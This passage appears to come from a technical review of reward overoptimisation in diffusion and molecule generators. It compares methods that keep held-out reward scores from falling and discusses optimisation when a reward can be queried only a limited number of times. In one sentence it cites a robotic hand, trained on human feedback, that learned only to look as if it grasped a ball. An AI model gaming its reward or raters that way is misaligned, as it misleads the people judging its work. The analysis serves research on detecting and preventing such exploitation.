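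This expected control score is the curve m(t) from the theory of tilting, which gives the average unseen reward at each level of the target reward. Selecting molecules by their optimisation score moves the average unseen reward along this curve. The average can fall below the curve only if the optimiser finds molecules that differ from ordinary molecules with the same optimisation score, and Langevin and colleagues found no sign of that.

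Their reply is a better defence of the generation algorithms than of the scores. If molecules that score 0.55 on one classifier score less than 0.2 on a comparable one, a chemist who picks the first classifier's top scorers is largely picking its mistakes, whether the molecules come from a generator or a catalogue. Only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR dataset are active, so with an even split each classifier would have learned from about 20 active examples. The comparison also needs held-out molecules that score as high as the generated ones, but the highest held-out scores for EGFR were between 0.5 and 0.6, so generated molecules that score higher can't be compared with any held-out ones.

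Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that generators may still exploit biases, and many generated molecules are unstable or impossible to synthesise. Recent reviews, including *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* and *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, still list exploiting the scoring function as a risk.

### Human ratings as a check

Only human ratings can show whether all the automatic scores are wrong together. Ba and colleagues report that their method won nearly 80% of comparisons in human evaluations. This is good evidence that training on several rewards at once can produce pictures people prefer. It is weaker evidence on whether a falling unseen score predicts human disapproval, because the method aims to raise several scores together. Ratings of runs in which the scores disagree, such as the one on CLIP alone, would be more informative. People could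 compare that run's images with the base model's and judge whether the gain in alignment outweighed the loss on the preference scores.

Hong and colleagues' results also include two measures of roughly the same quality that disagree, and human ratings could settle which is right. The first is ArtifactReward, a vision-language model they built with an automatically tuned instruction to look for unrealistic artefacts. It preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs, but they tuned the instruction on only about 200 labelled images, and any overlap with the test pairs would make this figure too high. Training on HPSv2, on the detector or on ORM did not meaningfully raise the ArtifactReward score, yet every one of those models improved in realism on the WISE benchmark. Fewer than half the images may contain the kind of fault that ArtifactReward is meant to detect, or the judge behind WISE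 may miss such faults.

Human raters miss some errors too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Someone rating images quickly can miss a sixth finger. Asking "Which picture do you prefer?" also mixes up looks and fit to the prompt, so the answer can't show whether the aesthetic score misjudged looks or fell short because it doesn't take the prompt into account. Asking separately which picture looks better and which fits the description better would distinguish the two.

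Such a study doesn't need to be large. The 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points with 400 independent comparisons and about 2.5 with 1,600. These sample sizes are enough to detect the large failures, but not small differences between two good methods.

### What a sound test needs

The control that Renz and colleagues used would be easy to copy for text-to-image models. A researcher could split the human choices used to train PickScore into two halves with no users in common, train a reward model on each half, optimise a generator for one model and track its score on the other. A third model, trained on the first half with a different seed, would show how much of any divergence comes from the data and how much from chance in training. Holding out half the data does real harm when a dataset has only 40 active molecules, but it should do little here. In Aouad and colleagues'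 formula, halving M lowers the data-dependent limit by about 3% if every response is relevant to every prompt, and by 5% if only one in a thousand is. It is unknown whether the formula holds for images.

Before interpreting a gap between the two halves, the researcher should measure how they disagree on the base model's images, as Langevin and colleagues did for molecules. This means scoring many base images for each prompt, estimating the average control score at each level of the target score, and calculating the control score the optimised model would have if it had only selected among such images. If its actual control score were well below that figure, this would show that the optimiser had done more than select. Under strong optimisation, the method has too little data because hardly any base images score as high on the target as the optimised ones.

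Two PickScores trained on different halves of the data would still share the CLIP-H backbone and the habits of the same web application's users. The test therefore also needs an unseen reward with another backbone and other annotators, such as ImageReward, and a few hundred human comparisons in which people judge looks and fit to the prompt separately. These comparisons should include images from both a moderately optimised checkpoint and the most heavily optimised one, because a reward that agrees with people 70% of the time on ordinary images may do much worse on the strange images that heavy optimisation can produce, and the verdict of overfitting depends on those images.

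## Which methods keep unseen scores from falling?

The best evidence is for DAS and DAV, two methods that search for good images during denoising. DAS only searches, while DAV also trains the model on the images it finds. When the target is the aesthetic score, both finish with ImageReward at about the base model's level or higher, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowers it sharply. Early stopping and KL penalties can also protect unseen scores, but they usually reduce the gain in the target reward.

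Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, which introduced DAV. They optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the aesthetic score and evaluated it with ImageReward. Diversity is the mean LPIPS distance, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (unseen) | Diversity |
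|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| DDPO | 6.83 (0.16) | 0.27 (1.01) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| TDPO | 6.78 (0.28) | 0.51 (0.47) | 0.39 (0.10) |
| DRaFT | 7.22 (0.22) | 0.19 (0.64) | 0.46 (0.04) |
| DAS | 7.22 (0.01) | 1.07 (0.03) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| DAV | 8.04 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.21) | 0.53 (0.03) |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 (0.04) | 1.13 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.01) |

DRaFT and DAS have the same average aesthetic score, 7.22, but DRaFT's ImageReward is 0.71 below the base model's, while DAS's is 0.17 above it.

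### Early stopping and KL penalties

Early stopping relies on most of the damage coming late in training. It needs no extra computation, but someone has to decide when to stop. Lee and colleagues evaluated DDPO and DRaFT at the last checkpoint before overoptimisation, and the average ImageReward of both was already far below the base model's. To protect ImageReward, they would have had to stop earlier and accept a lower aesthetic score. The large standard deviations also suggest that runs differed too much for one stopping point, fixed in advance, to suit them all.

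A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the base model, on the assumption that moving too far leads to images on which the reward model is unreliable. In a diffusion model, training applies the penalty at each denoising step. If the fine-tuned and base networks predict means μ and μ_base for the next image, and both add noise of standard deviation σ, the step's KL divergence is ‖μ − μ_base‖²/(2σ²). The sum over all steps is at least as large as the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. The penalty requires an extra run of the base network at every step and slows progress on the target reward.

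The evidence that a KL penalty protects unseen rewards is mixed. In He and colleagues' runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the penalty kept every unseen score at or above the base model's level, though the target reward ended lower than without it. But when Kim and colleagues added a KL penalty to AlignProp, the model still overoptimised the aesthetic score. The strength of the penalty may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 with target rewards that range from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues seem to have used the same coefficient (α) for AlignProp as for DAS, which was also 0.01 for the aesthetic score. But that score can rise by two points or more, so their penalty was probably weaker relative to the reward.

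### Why fine-tuning settles on a few kinds of image

Kim and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty minimises KL(p_θ‖p_tilt), where p_θ is the fine-tuned model's distribution and p_tilt is the tilted distribution. This divergence averages over the images the fine-tuned model produces, so it heavily penalises producing images that are rare under p_tilt but barely penalises leaving out images that are common there. Researchers call this behaviour mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of similar, probable images.

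The penalty for dropping part of the tilted distribution is small. Suppose a model produces only a part with total probability m and keeps that part in the right proportions. Its divergence from p_tilt is then −log m, so its objective is α·log(1/m) below the maximum. At α = 0.01, a model that drops half the tilted distribution loses the equivalent of 0.007 aesthetic points, and one that drops 99% of it loses 0.046. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over a batch of 256 images has a standard error of 0.031, so the noise in a single batch can hide most of the larger loss.

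Recovering a lost mode is also hard, because policy-gradient methods and backpropagation through the reward both learn from images that the current model generates. If the model now produces one kind of image only once in 10,000 outputs, a batch of 256 has about a 2.5% chance of containing an example.

However, the optimum has all the modes of the tilted distribution. KL(p_θ‖p_tilt) is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so an unrestricted model trained to the exact minimum would sample from the tilted distribution. Mode-seeking therefore arises in practice from limited networks and imperfect training.

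Kim and colleagues' own experiments support this qualification. They trained small diffusion models on two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, where missing modes are easy to see. Policy-gradient fine-tuning and backpropagation both missed modes of the tilted distribution, while gradient guidance covered them poorly and produced samples with low rewards. They then varied whether training started from the pre-trained model or from random weights, and whether the network had a built-in gradient of the target's log-probability. Only a model trained from random weights with the built-in gradient found all the modes. It minimised the same kind of divergence as the others, so the direction of the divergence can't be the whole cause of the missed modes.

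Losing modes explains a fall in diversity better than a fall in unseen scores. A model that kept a random tenth of the tilted distribution's modes would on average have the same ImageReward as the full distribution. For ImageReward to fall, fine-tuning must favour modes that score worse on it, and the mode-seeking argument does not explain why fine-tuning would favour them. Perhaps the easiest way to raise a reward from the base model is to apply one change, such as a painted style, to every picture.

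### A critic for each denoising step

Zhang and colleagues assume two other causes. First, DDPO and similar methods reward only the finished image, not the intermediate denoising steps. Second, reinforcement learning systems tend to overfit their early experience, a problem known as primacy bias. TDPO addresses the first cause, and TDPO-R addresses both.

TDPO's critic takes a noisy image x_t and predicts the reward R of the finished image. It decodes x_t into pixels, then passes it through the target reward model's encoder and a small five-layer network. The reward for the next step is R − v(x_t), where v(x_t) is the critic's prediction, so training reinforces steps that led to a higher reward than predicted and discourages those that led to a lower one. The critic learns alongside the generator by minimising (v(x_t) − R)².

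Subtracting the prediction v(x_t) reduces the noise in the policy gradient but leaves its average unchanged, because v(x_t) depends on the noisy image before the step, not on the step the model then takes. TDPO should therefore have the same average gradient as a method that rewards every step with R, leaving aside the clipping of large updates. Any protection against overoptimisation would have to come from less noisy updates or from the way TDPO groups images into updates. This makes the first diagnosis less convincing but doesn't cast doubt on the measured curves.

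TDPO-R adds the resets, which give the critic's active neurons new random weights every ten epochs. Zhang and colleagues divide each neuron's average absolute output by the average for its layer, and call the neuron dormant if the result is zero and active otherwise. The share of dormant neurons grew slowly during training, and neurons that became dormant stayed dormant. Resetting the dormant neurons made overoptimisation worse, and resetting every neuron made it worse by a smaller amount. Resetting only the active neurons reduced overoptimisation and preserved the ImageReward score better than a KL penalty did.

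Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons act as regularisation. The results could also mean, more simply, that a critic with fewer working neurons overfits less. Forgetting alone can't explain the benefit, because resetting every neuron erases just as much. Resetting active neurons fails on the generator, where it destroyed what the model had learned.

Lee and colleagues' table is an independent check on TDPO, though they don't mention the resets. TDPO and DDPO have almost the same aesthetic score, and TDPO's ImageReward is higher by 0.24. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' claim, but the standard deviations are much larger than the difference. Both ImageReward scores are well below the base model's, and TDPO has the lowest diversity in the table.

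TDPO's small critic adds little computation, and TDPO needed fewer reward queries than DDPO to raise each of the three target rewards. But it needs access to the reward model's encoder, which a black-box reward doesn't provide. When Zhang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 but gave the critic the aesthetic predictor's encoder instead of HPSv2's, the target reward rose much less.

### Searching with several candidates

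DAS leaves the model's weights alone and tries to sample from the tilted distribution directly. Kim and colleagues assume that fine-tuning fails by losing modes, and that gradient guidance fails because its one-jump guess at the finished image is inaccurate. Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, a standard technique that moves a group of candidates, called particles, through a series of intermediate distributions. DAS usually has 16 particles and 100 denoising steps, and it works as follows:

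1. Start each particle as an independent image of pure noise.
2. For each particle x_t, predict the finished image in one jump and score it. Call this predicted reward r̂(x_t).
3. Propose the next image by taking an ordinary denoising step, shifted by σ_t²·(λ/α)·∇r̂(x_t) towards a higher predicted reward. Here σ_t is the noise level of the step and λ is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Give each proposal a weight that corrects for the errors of this shift.
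5. If a few particles hold most of the total weight, copy the heavy ones and discard the light ones. Then return to the second step.

The weight is what separates DAS from plain guidance. Write p_base(x_{t−1}|x_t) for the base model's probability of the step and m(x_{t−1}|x_t) for the probability under the shifted proposal. The weight is

w = [p_base(x_{t−1}|x_t)·exp(λ_{t−1}·r̂(x_{t−1})/α)] / [m(x_{t−1}|x_t)·exp(λ_t·r̂(x_t)/α)].

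A particle gains weight if its predicted reward has risen and loses weight if the gradient pushed it somewhere the base model would seldom have reached. To survive, it therefore needs both a high predicted reward and a path that the base model could plausibly have taken.

DAS resamples only when the effective sample size, 1/ΣW², drops below a threshold, where the W are the particles' weights scaled to sum to one. With 16 particles, the effective sample size is 16 if the weights are equal and 1 if one particle holds all the weight. DAS doesn't resample at every step because the repeated copying would soon leave 16 descendants of the same particle.

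The last component is tempering, which raises λ gradually from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 and α = 0.01, a particle whose predicted aesthetic score is 0.1 higher than another's gets e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the weight. In the early steps, predictions are blurry and differences of 0.1 mean little, so weighting this strong would eliminate nearly every candidate because of noise. DAS therefore sets λ = 1.008ⁿ − 1 after n steps, up to a maximum of 1, which it reaches after about 90 steps. After ten steps, λ is 0.083, and the same difference in score gives a particle only 2.3 times the weight.

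Tempering kept ImageReward high in Kim and colleagues' ablation, where four or eight particles with tempering did better than 32 without it. A faster schedule that reached full strength after about 30 steps worked nearly as well, and so did one that adjusted λ automatically to keep the effective sample size near a chosen value. Tempering also kept the noisy images closer to those the base model normally produces during sampling. Guidance that pushes images away from these gives the denoising network inputs it was not trained to handle, which would lower ImageReward however good the target reward is.

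Kim and colleagues ran a test with up to 128 particles, using PickScore as the target reward and HPSv2 as the unseen one. DAS stayed ahead of best-of-N on both rewards for the same amount of computation. It also beat a plain sequential Monte Carlo sampler without the gradient shift or tempering, although that sampler gained more from extra particles than best-of-N did.

In best-of-N, a larger N optimises the reward more strongly, because the method picks the highest-scoring image from a larger set. In DAS, the target distribution depends only on α, and adding particles approximates it more closely. A good HPSv2 score at 128 particles therefore shows that a closer approximation did no visible harm at that α, but a smaller α might still lower the score.

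DAS repeats its search for every prompt. With 16 particles and 100 steps, that takes 1,600 runs of the denoising network, each with a gradient through that network and the reward model. Using four particles, as Kim and colleagues did for the gains they report on SDXL, cuts this to a quarter. The reward must also be differentiable, unless a surrogate replaces it.

### What asymptotic exactness guarantees

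Kim and colleagues prove that DAS is asymptotically exact, meaning that any average computed from the weighted particles converges to its true value under the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows without limit. This covers diversity as well as reward, since the proportions of different kinds of image also converge. The proof assumes that the reward and its gradient are bounded and that the noisy images stay within a bounded region. Gaussian noise violates the last condition, but cutting off its extreme tails would fix this and make no practical difference to the results.

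The theorem gives no estimate of how close 4 or 16 particles come. A second result is that tempering never raises an upper bound on the variance of these averages, but the variance itself could still rise. The bounds with and without tempering can also be equal, because they depend on the worst steps and tempering ends at full strength. The ablation is better evidence for tempering than this proof.

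More importantly, exact sampling only means sampling correctly from the tilted distribution for a given α, and that distribution can be bad if α is too small, as the earlier example with glitched images shows. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing α so that the reward gradient is within a factor of five of ordinary guidance in size, then searching for the best value. This keeps the sampler stable, but it doesn't identify the point where the target reward stops tracking quality.

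Their success at α = 0.01 may therefore depend partly on the sampler's limits, since sampling with 16 particles probably falls well short of the exact solution. If so, the small number of candidates and the weights, which favour plausible paths, also restrain the optimisation. To test this, researchers could run DAS on the aesthetic score with hundreds of particles, instead of the published maximum of 32 for this target, and see whether ImageReward starts to fall.

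### Training on what the search finds

DAV is designed to provide the benefits of a search without running one each time the model is used. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses under reinforcement learning to mode-seeking, and those under backpropagation to sharp, unreliable reward gradients. Their method alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, the current model generates images using a search. At each denoising step, it draws several candidates, shifted along the reward gradient if there is one, and resamples them according to predicted reward. The method gives less weight to predictions from noisier images, which has much the same effect as DAS's tempering. In the second phase, training makes the model more likely to take the denoising steps that the search found.

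The second phase minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q‖p_θ), where q is the distribution of the search's results. This divergence averages over those results, so it is large if the model gives almost no probability to some of them. If the model gives zero probability to even 1% of q, the divergence is infinite, whereas the same omission adds −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats in the usual direction. The model can still only learn the modes that the search visits.

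DAV has no fixed target, however, because each round tilts the current model instead of the base model. If every round were exact and all predictions had equal weight, k rounds would produce a distribution proportional to p_base·exp(k·r/α). The number of rounds would then set the strength of optimisation, and DAV would need early stopping like any other method. Lee and colleagues also tested a version with a KL penalty towards the base model, and the results fit this account. After 100 epochs, plain DAV had the highest aesthetic score in the table, but lower diversity and ImageReward than the penalised version.

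Compared with DAS, the penalised version has a slightly higher ImageReward, a slightly lower aesthetic score and clearly lower diversity, but generating images with it takes no more compute than usual. When Lee and colleagues combined the two approaches by running the search again on the penalised model, the aesthetic score rose to 8.66 and ImageReward stayed at 1.14. This is a strong result, but ImageReward misses some flaws, and an aesthetic score this high is well outside the range in which anyone has carefully checked the predictor.

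DAV works with rewards that have no gradient, because the search can sample and select. Lee and colleagues applied it to image compressibility and DNA sequence design. However, it requires a search in every round of training.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

He and colleagues accept that a KL penalty prevents overoptimisation but object to applying it to every image. If the target reward ranks two images correctly, the penalty needlessly keeps the model from favouring the better one. GARDO therefore applies the penalty only to images whose target reward seems too high.

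For each image in a batch, GARDO computes a win rate under the target reward, which is the share of the other images that it beats. It then subtracts the average of the image's win rates under the aesthetic score and ImageReward to get a suspicion score. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the target reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest suspicion scores.

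GARDO makes two further changes to keep the model from stalling. It replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the divergence between them passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates. It also multiplies the training signal of each above-average image by that image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the vision network DINOv3. Below-average images get no bonus, so the training doesn't reward images for being unusual when they score poorly.

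That leaves PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 as unseen rewards.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Target score | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | text 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| GARDO on text, 600 steps | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 |
| GARDO on text, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 |
| GARDO on GenEval | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 |
| GARDO on GenEval, no diversity bonus | 0.95 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 |

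At a text accuracy of 0.92, GARDO's HPSv3 is 9.75, compared with 8.32 for the modified GRPO without a penalty. On GenEval, standard GRPO without a penalty reached the same target score as GARDO, but its HPSv3 was only 6.73. Because the target rewards are equal, these comparisons are good evidence that GARDO improves the trade-off between target reward and HPSv3. But even with GARDO, HPSv3 ends below the base model's level on GenEval, and on text it drops below that level as training continues from 600 to 1,400 steps.

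The diversity bonus helps a good deal, since removing it lowers HPSv3 on GenEval by 0.66. It also raises measured diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the base model's 21.84. That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the measure uses the same kind of distance between image features that the bonus rewards.

GARDO also let the model learn more from optimisation. In He and colleagues' counting experiment, the model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the model trained without a penalty.

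The method's weak point is its reliance on the two auxiliary rewards. If the target, the aesthetic score and ImageReward all overrate the same images, their win rates will agree and the penalty won't apply. The method also replaces its reference model repeatedly, so nothing keeps the final model close to the base model. He and colleagues describe the extra computation for images as negligible, but they leave open whether the method scales to video, where auxiliary rewards would need more computation.

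### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, attribute the fall in unseen scores to the reward model's gradients. Tiny changes to an image, known as adversarial attacks, can alter an image classifier's output without changing what people see. A generator trained by backpropagation through a reward model can learn to add such changes to its own images.

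They measure this vulnerability as sharpness, the average drop in reward when each image moves a small distance ρ in the worst direction:

S = E[r(x) − min_{‖ε‖<ρ} r(x + ε)].

For small ρ, the drop is about ρ times the length of the reward's gradient, so S measures how steep the reward is. When Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weak evidence that sharpness lowers the other two scores, because they were measured over the course of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will be correlated.

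Kim and Sim provide a better test by changing the training. They replace the reward with its lowest value nearby, which penalises steep regions. At each update they move the generated image a short way in the direction that lowers its reward fastest, do the same to the generator's weights, and compute the gradient from there. The reward model needs no retraining. The table shows results for three of the four methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, first without this flattening and then with it. The images were generated from the HPSv2 test prompts, and the HPSv2 and PickScore values are multiplied by 100.

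| Method | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.90 |

Flattening raised both unseen scores in every row, but it also raised the target score. For ReFL, the extra gain is about what one would expect from the higher target score alone. PickScore rose by 0.124 per point of HPSv2 without flattening and by 0.129 with it, while ImageReward rose by 0.076 and 0.079 respectively. AlignProp gained much more from flattening, but it was a weak baseline because it had barely improved its target score beforehand. ReFL without flattening beats AlignProp with flattening on all three scores.

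There is clearer evidence of protection on Stable Diffusion 3, though the effect is small. Without flattening, ReFL and DRTune, another backpropagation method, lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33 respectively. With flattening, both finished at 22.41 and had a higher HPSv2. Because PickScore fell so little without flattening, these experiments don't show whether flattening would prevent the large losses seen with the aesthetic score.

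Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images made with and without flattening, using SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and to judge looks and fit to the prompt separately. The flattened versions won 57% to 65% of comparisons on looks and 57% to 68% on fit. Kim and Sim caution that the study is too small for firm conclusions, but it suggests that the higher scores reflect something people can see. Flattening roughly doubles the computation for each update, because the generator has to produce the images again with the shifted weights. It also requires a differentiable reward.

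### Combining rewards

A more direct way to stop an unseen reward from falling is to optimise it as well. The covariance identity shows when this works. If the target is w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2, then as optimisation gets stronger, r2 changes at the rate

w·Cov(r1, r2) + (1 − w)·Var(r2).

The second term is never negative, so r2 keeps rising as long as that term outweighs any negative first term. In the earlier example with ordinary, polished and glitched images, the covariance at b = 1 was −0.306 and the variance of r2 was 0.652. Switching to a mixed target at that point would raise r2 for any w below 0.68. A third reward r3 changes at the rate w·Cov(r1, r3) + (1 − w)·Cov(r2, r3), which can still be negative, so adding r2 to the target does not guarantee that r3 won't fall.

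One can also fine-tune a separate model for each reward and average the models' weights, which allows a new balance between rewards without retraining. Kim and colleagues did this with DDPO and AlignProp for the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, and also fine-tuned models directly on an equal mixture of the two. DAS reached combinations of the scores that neither approach matched, and it needed no training for each new balance. But both scores were targets, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to unseen rewards.

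Combining rewards can slow progress on the main target. He et al. trained a model with weights of 0.8 on text accuracy and 0.1 each on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Its text accuracy rose much more slowly than GARDO's, which uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward only to choose which images to penalise.

Either use makes those rewards unsuitable as tests. They are hard to replace, because only a few scores are in common use and several of them share a CLIP backbone. ImageReward is especially hard to replace. It has a different backbone, and on Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and faulty images it identified the faulty one far more often than HPSv2 or the aesthetic score did. A developer who adds it to the target would need either a new reward, trained on other people's choices, or human raters for testing.

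## How can a reward be optimised when it can be queried only a limited number of times?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the optimiser can score an unlimited number of images, and several also need the reward's gradient. Both requirements can be met when the reward model runs on the developer's own computer, but not when each score requires a laboratory assay, a person's time or a paid call to someone else's model. Such a black-box reward returns a score but no gradient, and its workings are hidden. Each request to score one output is a reward query. DDPO's 50,000 queries would be far too many here, and Kim and colleagues set a limit of 1,024.

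With a limited number of queries, an optimiser can use a surrogate, a model fitted to the scores collected so far, in place of the reward between queries. The surrogate takes little compute, so the optimiser can evaluate it as many times as needed, and it has a gradient even if the reward has none. For example, Kim and colleagues use a surrogate to optimise the file size of a compressed image, which has no gradient with respect to the pixels.

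The base model also saves queries, because most possible outputs are not worth scoring. One task in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is to generate a brightly fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long. There are about 10³⁰⁸ sequences of that length, and hardly any would fold into a working protein. A diffusion model trained on real proteins mostly proposes plausible ones, so fewer assays are wasted on sequences that don't work.

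### One round of the loop

Uehara and colleagues' method, SEIKO, repeats five steps:

1. Generate a batch of images with the current model, which in the first round is the base model.
2. Query the reward once for each image.
3. Add the images and their scores to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Refit the surrogate to all the data, and estimate how uncertain its predictions are.
5. Optimise the model against the surrogate, without querying the reward.

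Their image experiment ran for four rounds, with batches of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 images. Large batches suit laboratories, which can run many assays at once, but they give the optimiser fewer chances to adjust to the scores. The last batch used 53% of the 15,360 queries, and its scores could influence only the final update.

### Which images are worth a query?

SEIKO adds an uncertainty bonus, ĝ(x), to the surrogate's prediction, r̂(x). The bonus is larger for images unlike those already scored. Without it, the optimiser could settle on whatever kind of image happened to score well in the first batch and never query other kinds. Uehara and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the bonus.

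The first uses a linear surrogate and an upper confidence bound (UCB). Let φ(x) be a list of d numerical features of image x, such as the last layer of a neural network, and let y_j be the score of image x_j. Then

A = λI + Σ_j φ(x_j)·φ(x_j)ᵀ
r̂(x) = φ(x)ᵀ·A⁻¹·Σ_j φ(x_j)·y_j
ĝ(x) = C·min(1, √(φ(x)ᵀ·A⁻¹·φ(x))).

The matrix A records how much data there is in each direction of feature space. The constant λ keeps the calculation stable when data are scarce, and C sets the size of the bonus.

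In an invented example, one feature marks painted pictures and another marks photographs. The data contain 24 painted pictures, whose scores total 17.5, and three photographs, whose scores total 2.0. With λ = 1, the surrogate predicts 17.5/25 = 0.70 for a painted picture and 2.0/4 = 0.50 for a photograph. With C = 1, the bonuses are √(1/25) and √(1/4).

| Next image | Already scored | Prediction | Bonus | Total |
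|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted picture | 24 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Photograph | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The bonus sends the next query to a photograph instead of a painted picture. It shrinks with each photograph scored, so if new photographs score about as well as the first three, the method will switch to painted pictures after eight more queries. If C were below two-thirds, the next query would still go to a painted picture.

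The second way is a bootstrap ensemble, which suits neural networks. It draws several new datasets from the collected scores, sampling with replacement, so each repeats some images and omits others. It then trains one surrogate on each dataset and uses the highest prediction for each image. Suppose four surrogates predict 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 for a painted picture, and 0.30, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.76 for a photograph. The averages are again 0.70 and 0.50, but the highest predictions are 0.71 and 0.76, so the photograph gets the next query. One weakness is that the surrogates can all make similar wrong predictions, especially for images unlike any in the data, which makes the implied bonus small where a large one would be most useful.

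### How SEIKO updates the model

In round i, SEIKO fine-tunes the model to

maximise E_p[r̂_i(x) + ĝ_i(x)] − α·KL(p‖p_base) − β·KL(p‖p_{i−1}),

where p_{i−1} is the model from the previous round. The first penalty keeps the outputs plausible, and the second limits how far a single refit of the surrogate can move the model. The exact solution is

p_i ∝ exp((r̂_i + ĝ_i)/(α + β)) · p_{i−1}^{β/(α+β)} · p_base^{α/(α+β)}.

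The solution is a tilted distribution that starts from a blend of the base model and the previous round's model. Outputs that the base model never produces have zero probability in every round. SEIKO approximates the solution by backpropagating through the surrogate and the bonus, which both have gradients.

In their theory, Uehara and colleagues set β to α·(i − 1), so the second penalty grows each round. Substituting this into the solution repeatedly gives p_i ∝ p_base·exp(f_i/α), where f_i is the average of surrogate plus bonus over rounds 1 to i. This averaging limits the damage from one bad refit, but it gives the surrogate fitted to the first small batch as much weight as the latest one.

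The bonus affects the model in proportion to its size relative to α + β. Uehara and colleagues list C = 0.01 and β = 1 for the image experiment. The bonus can't exceed C, so in a single round it could make one image at most about 1% more likely relative to another. In the protein experiment, where C = 0.002 and β = 0.01, the maximum is about 22%. If the code follows the published formula and settings, the UCB bonus can hardly have changed which images were queried.

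### What the regret guarantee assumes

Uehara and colleagues judge a model by J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − α·KL(p‖p_base), where r is the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is the amount by which the average J over K rounds falls short of that of some better distribution π. They prove that, with high probability, every π satisfies

J(π) − (1/K)·Σ_i J(p_i) ≤ (2/K)·Σ_i E_{p_i}[ĝ_i(x)].

The proof assumes that the bonus is at least as large as the surrogate's error. The surrogate plus the bonus is therefore never below the reward, and exceeds it by at most twice the bonus. A model that maximises this optimistic estimate can have a low J only if it produces images with large bonuses. Querying the reward on those images shrinks the bonuses, so the model can't keep having a low J for this reason.

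For a linear surrogate with d features, the bound on regret after K rounds is proportional to d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The CLIP vectors used by the aesthetic predictor have 768 features, so after 1,024 rounds of one query each, d/√K is 24. A bound that large guarantees nothing, because the unmodified base model already has a regret of at most 1. Bringing d/√K down to 1 would take about 590,000 queries. Uehara and colleagues note that for Gaussian processes and neural networks, an effective dimension can replace d. This may be much smaller, so the method could do far better than the linear bound suggests.

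The guarantee also requires the bonus to cover the surrogate's error on every output the base model can produce. For the linear surrogate, the true reward must be a linear function of the features and C must be large enough. With C = 0.01, the surrogate would have to predict every image's score to within 0.01, which is implausible if the scores are ordinary aesthetic scores. The aesthetic score is otherwise easy to approximate because its predictor is built on CLIP, so a surrogate that uses CLIP vectors has almost the right form from the start, whereas a surrogate for a laboratory assay would not have this advantage.

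The theorem also requires each round of fine-tuning to reach the exact solution. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of Gaussians, fine-tuning missed whole modes, which gives reason to doubt that it does. Uehara and colleagues list a single value of β for each experiment, whereas the theorem requires β to grow. Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would cover only the reward being queried, so scores on unseen rewards could still fall.

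### Sampling without fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues keep SEIKO's loop but replace the fine-tuning with their sampler, DAS. In round i, they sample from

p_i ∝ p_base·exp((r̂_i + ĝ_i)/α).

There is no penalty for moving away from the previous round's distribution. The surrogate is a small network that takes vectors from a frozen CLIP encoder as input. With α set to 0.005, a bonus of 0.01 would make an image e² ≈ 7 times as likely, so even a tiny bonus can drive exploration. Each run uses four candidates instead of 16 to save computation. The search is still slow, but that matters little if every score requires an assay.

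DAS starts from the base model each round, which helps when an early surrogate was wrong. Suppose the first surrogate scores photographs too low. A model fine-tuned on it may stop producing them, and the loop then never collects the scores that would correct the error. DAS can produce photographs again as soon as a refit or the bonus favours them. Kim and colleagues argue that more varied samples also produce a more reliable surrogate. However, DAS uses only the latest surrogate, so its target can change abruptly from one round to the next.

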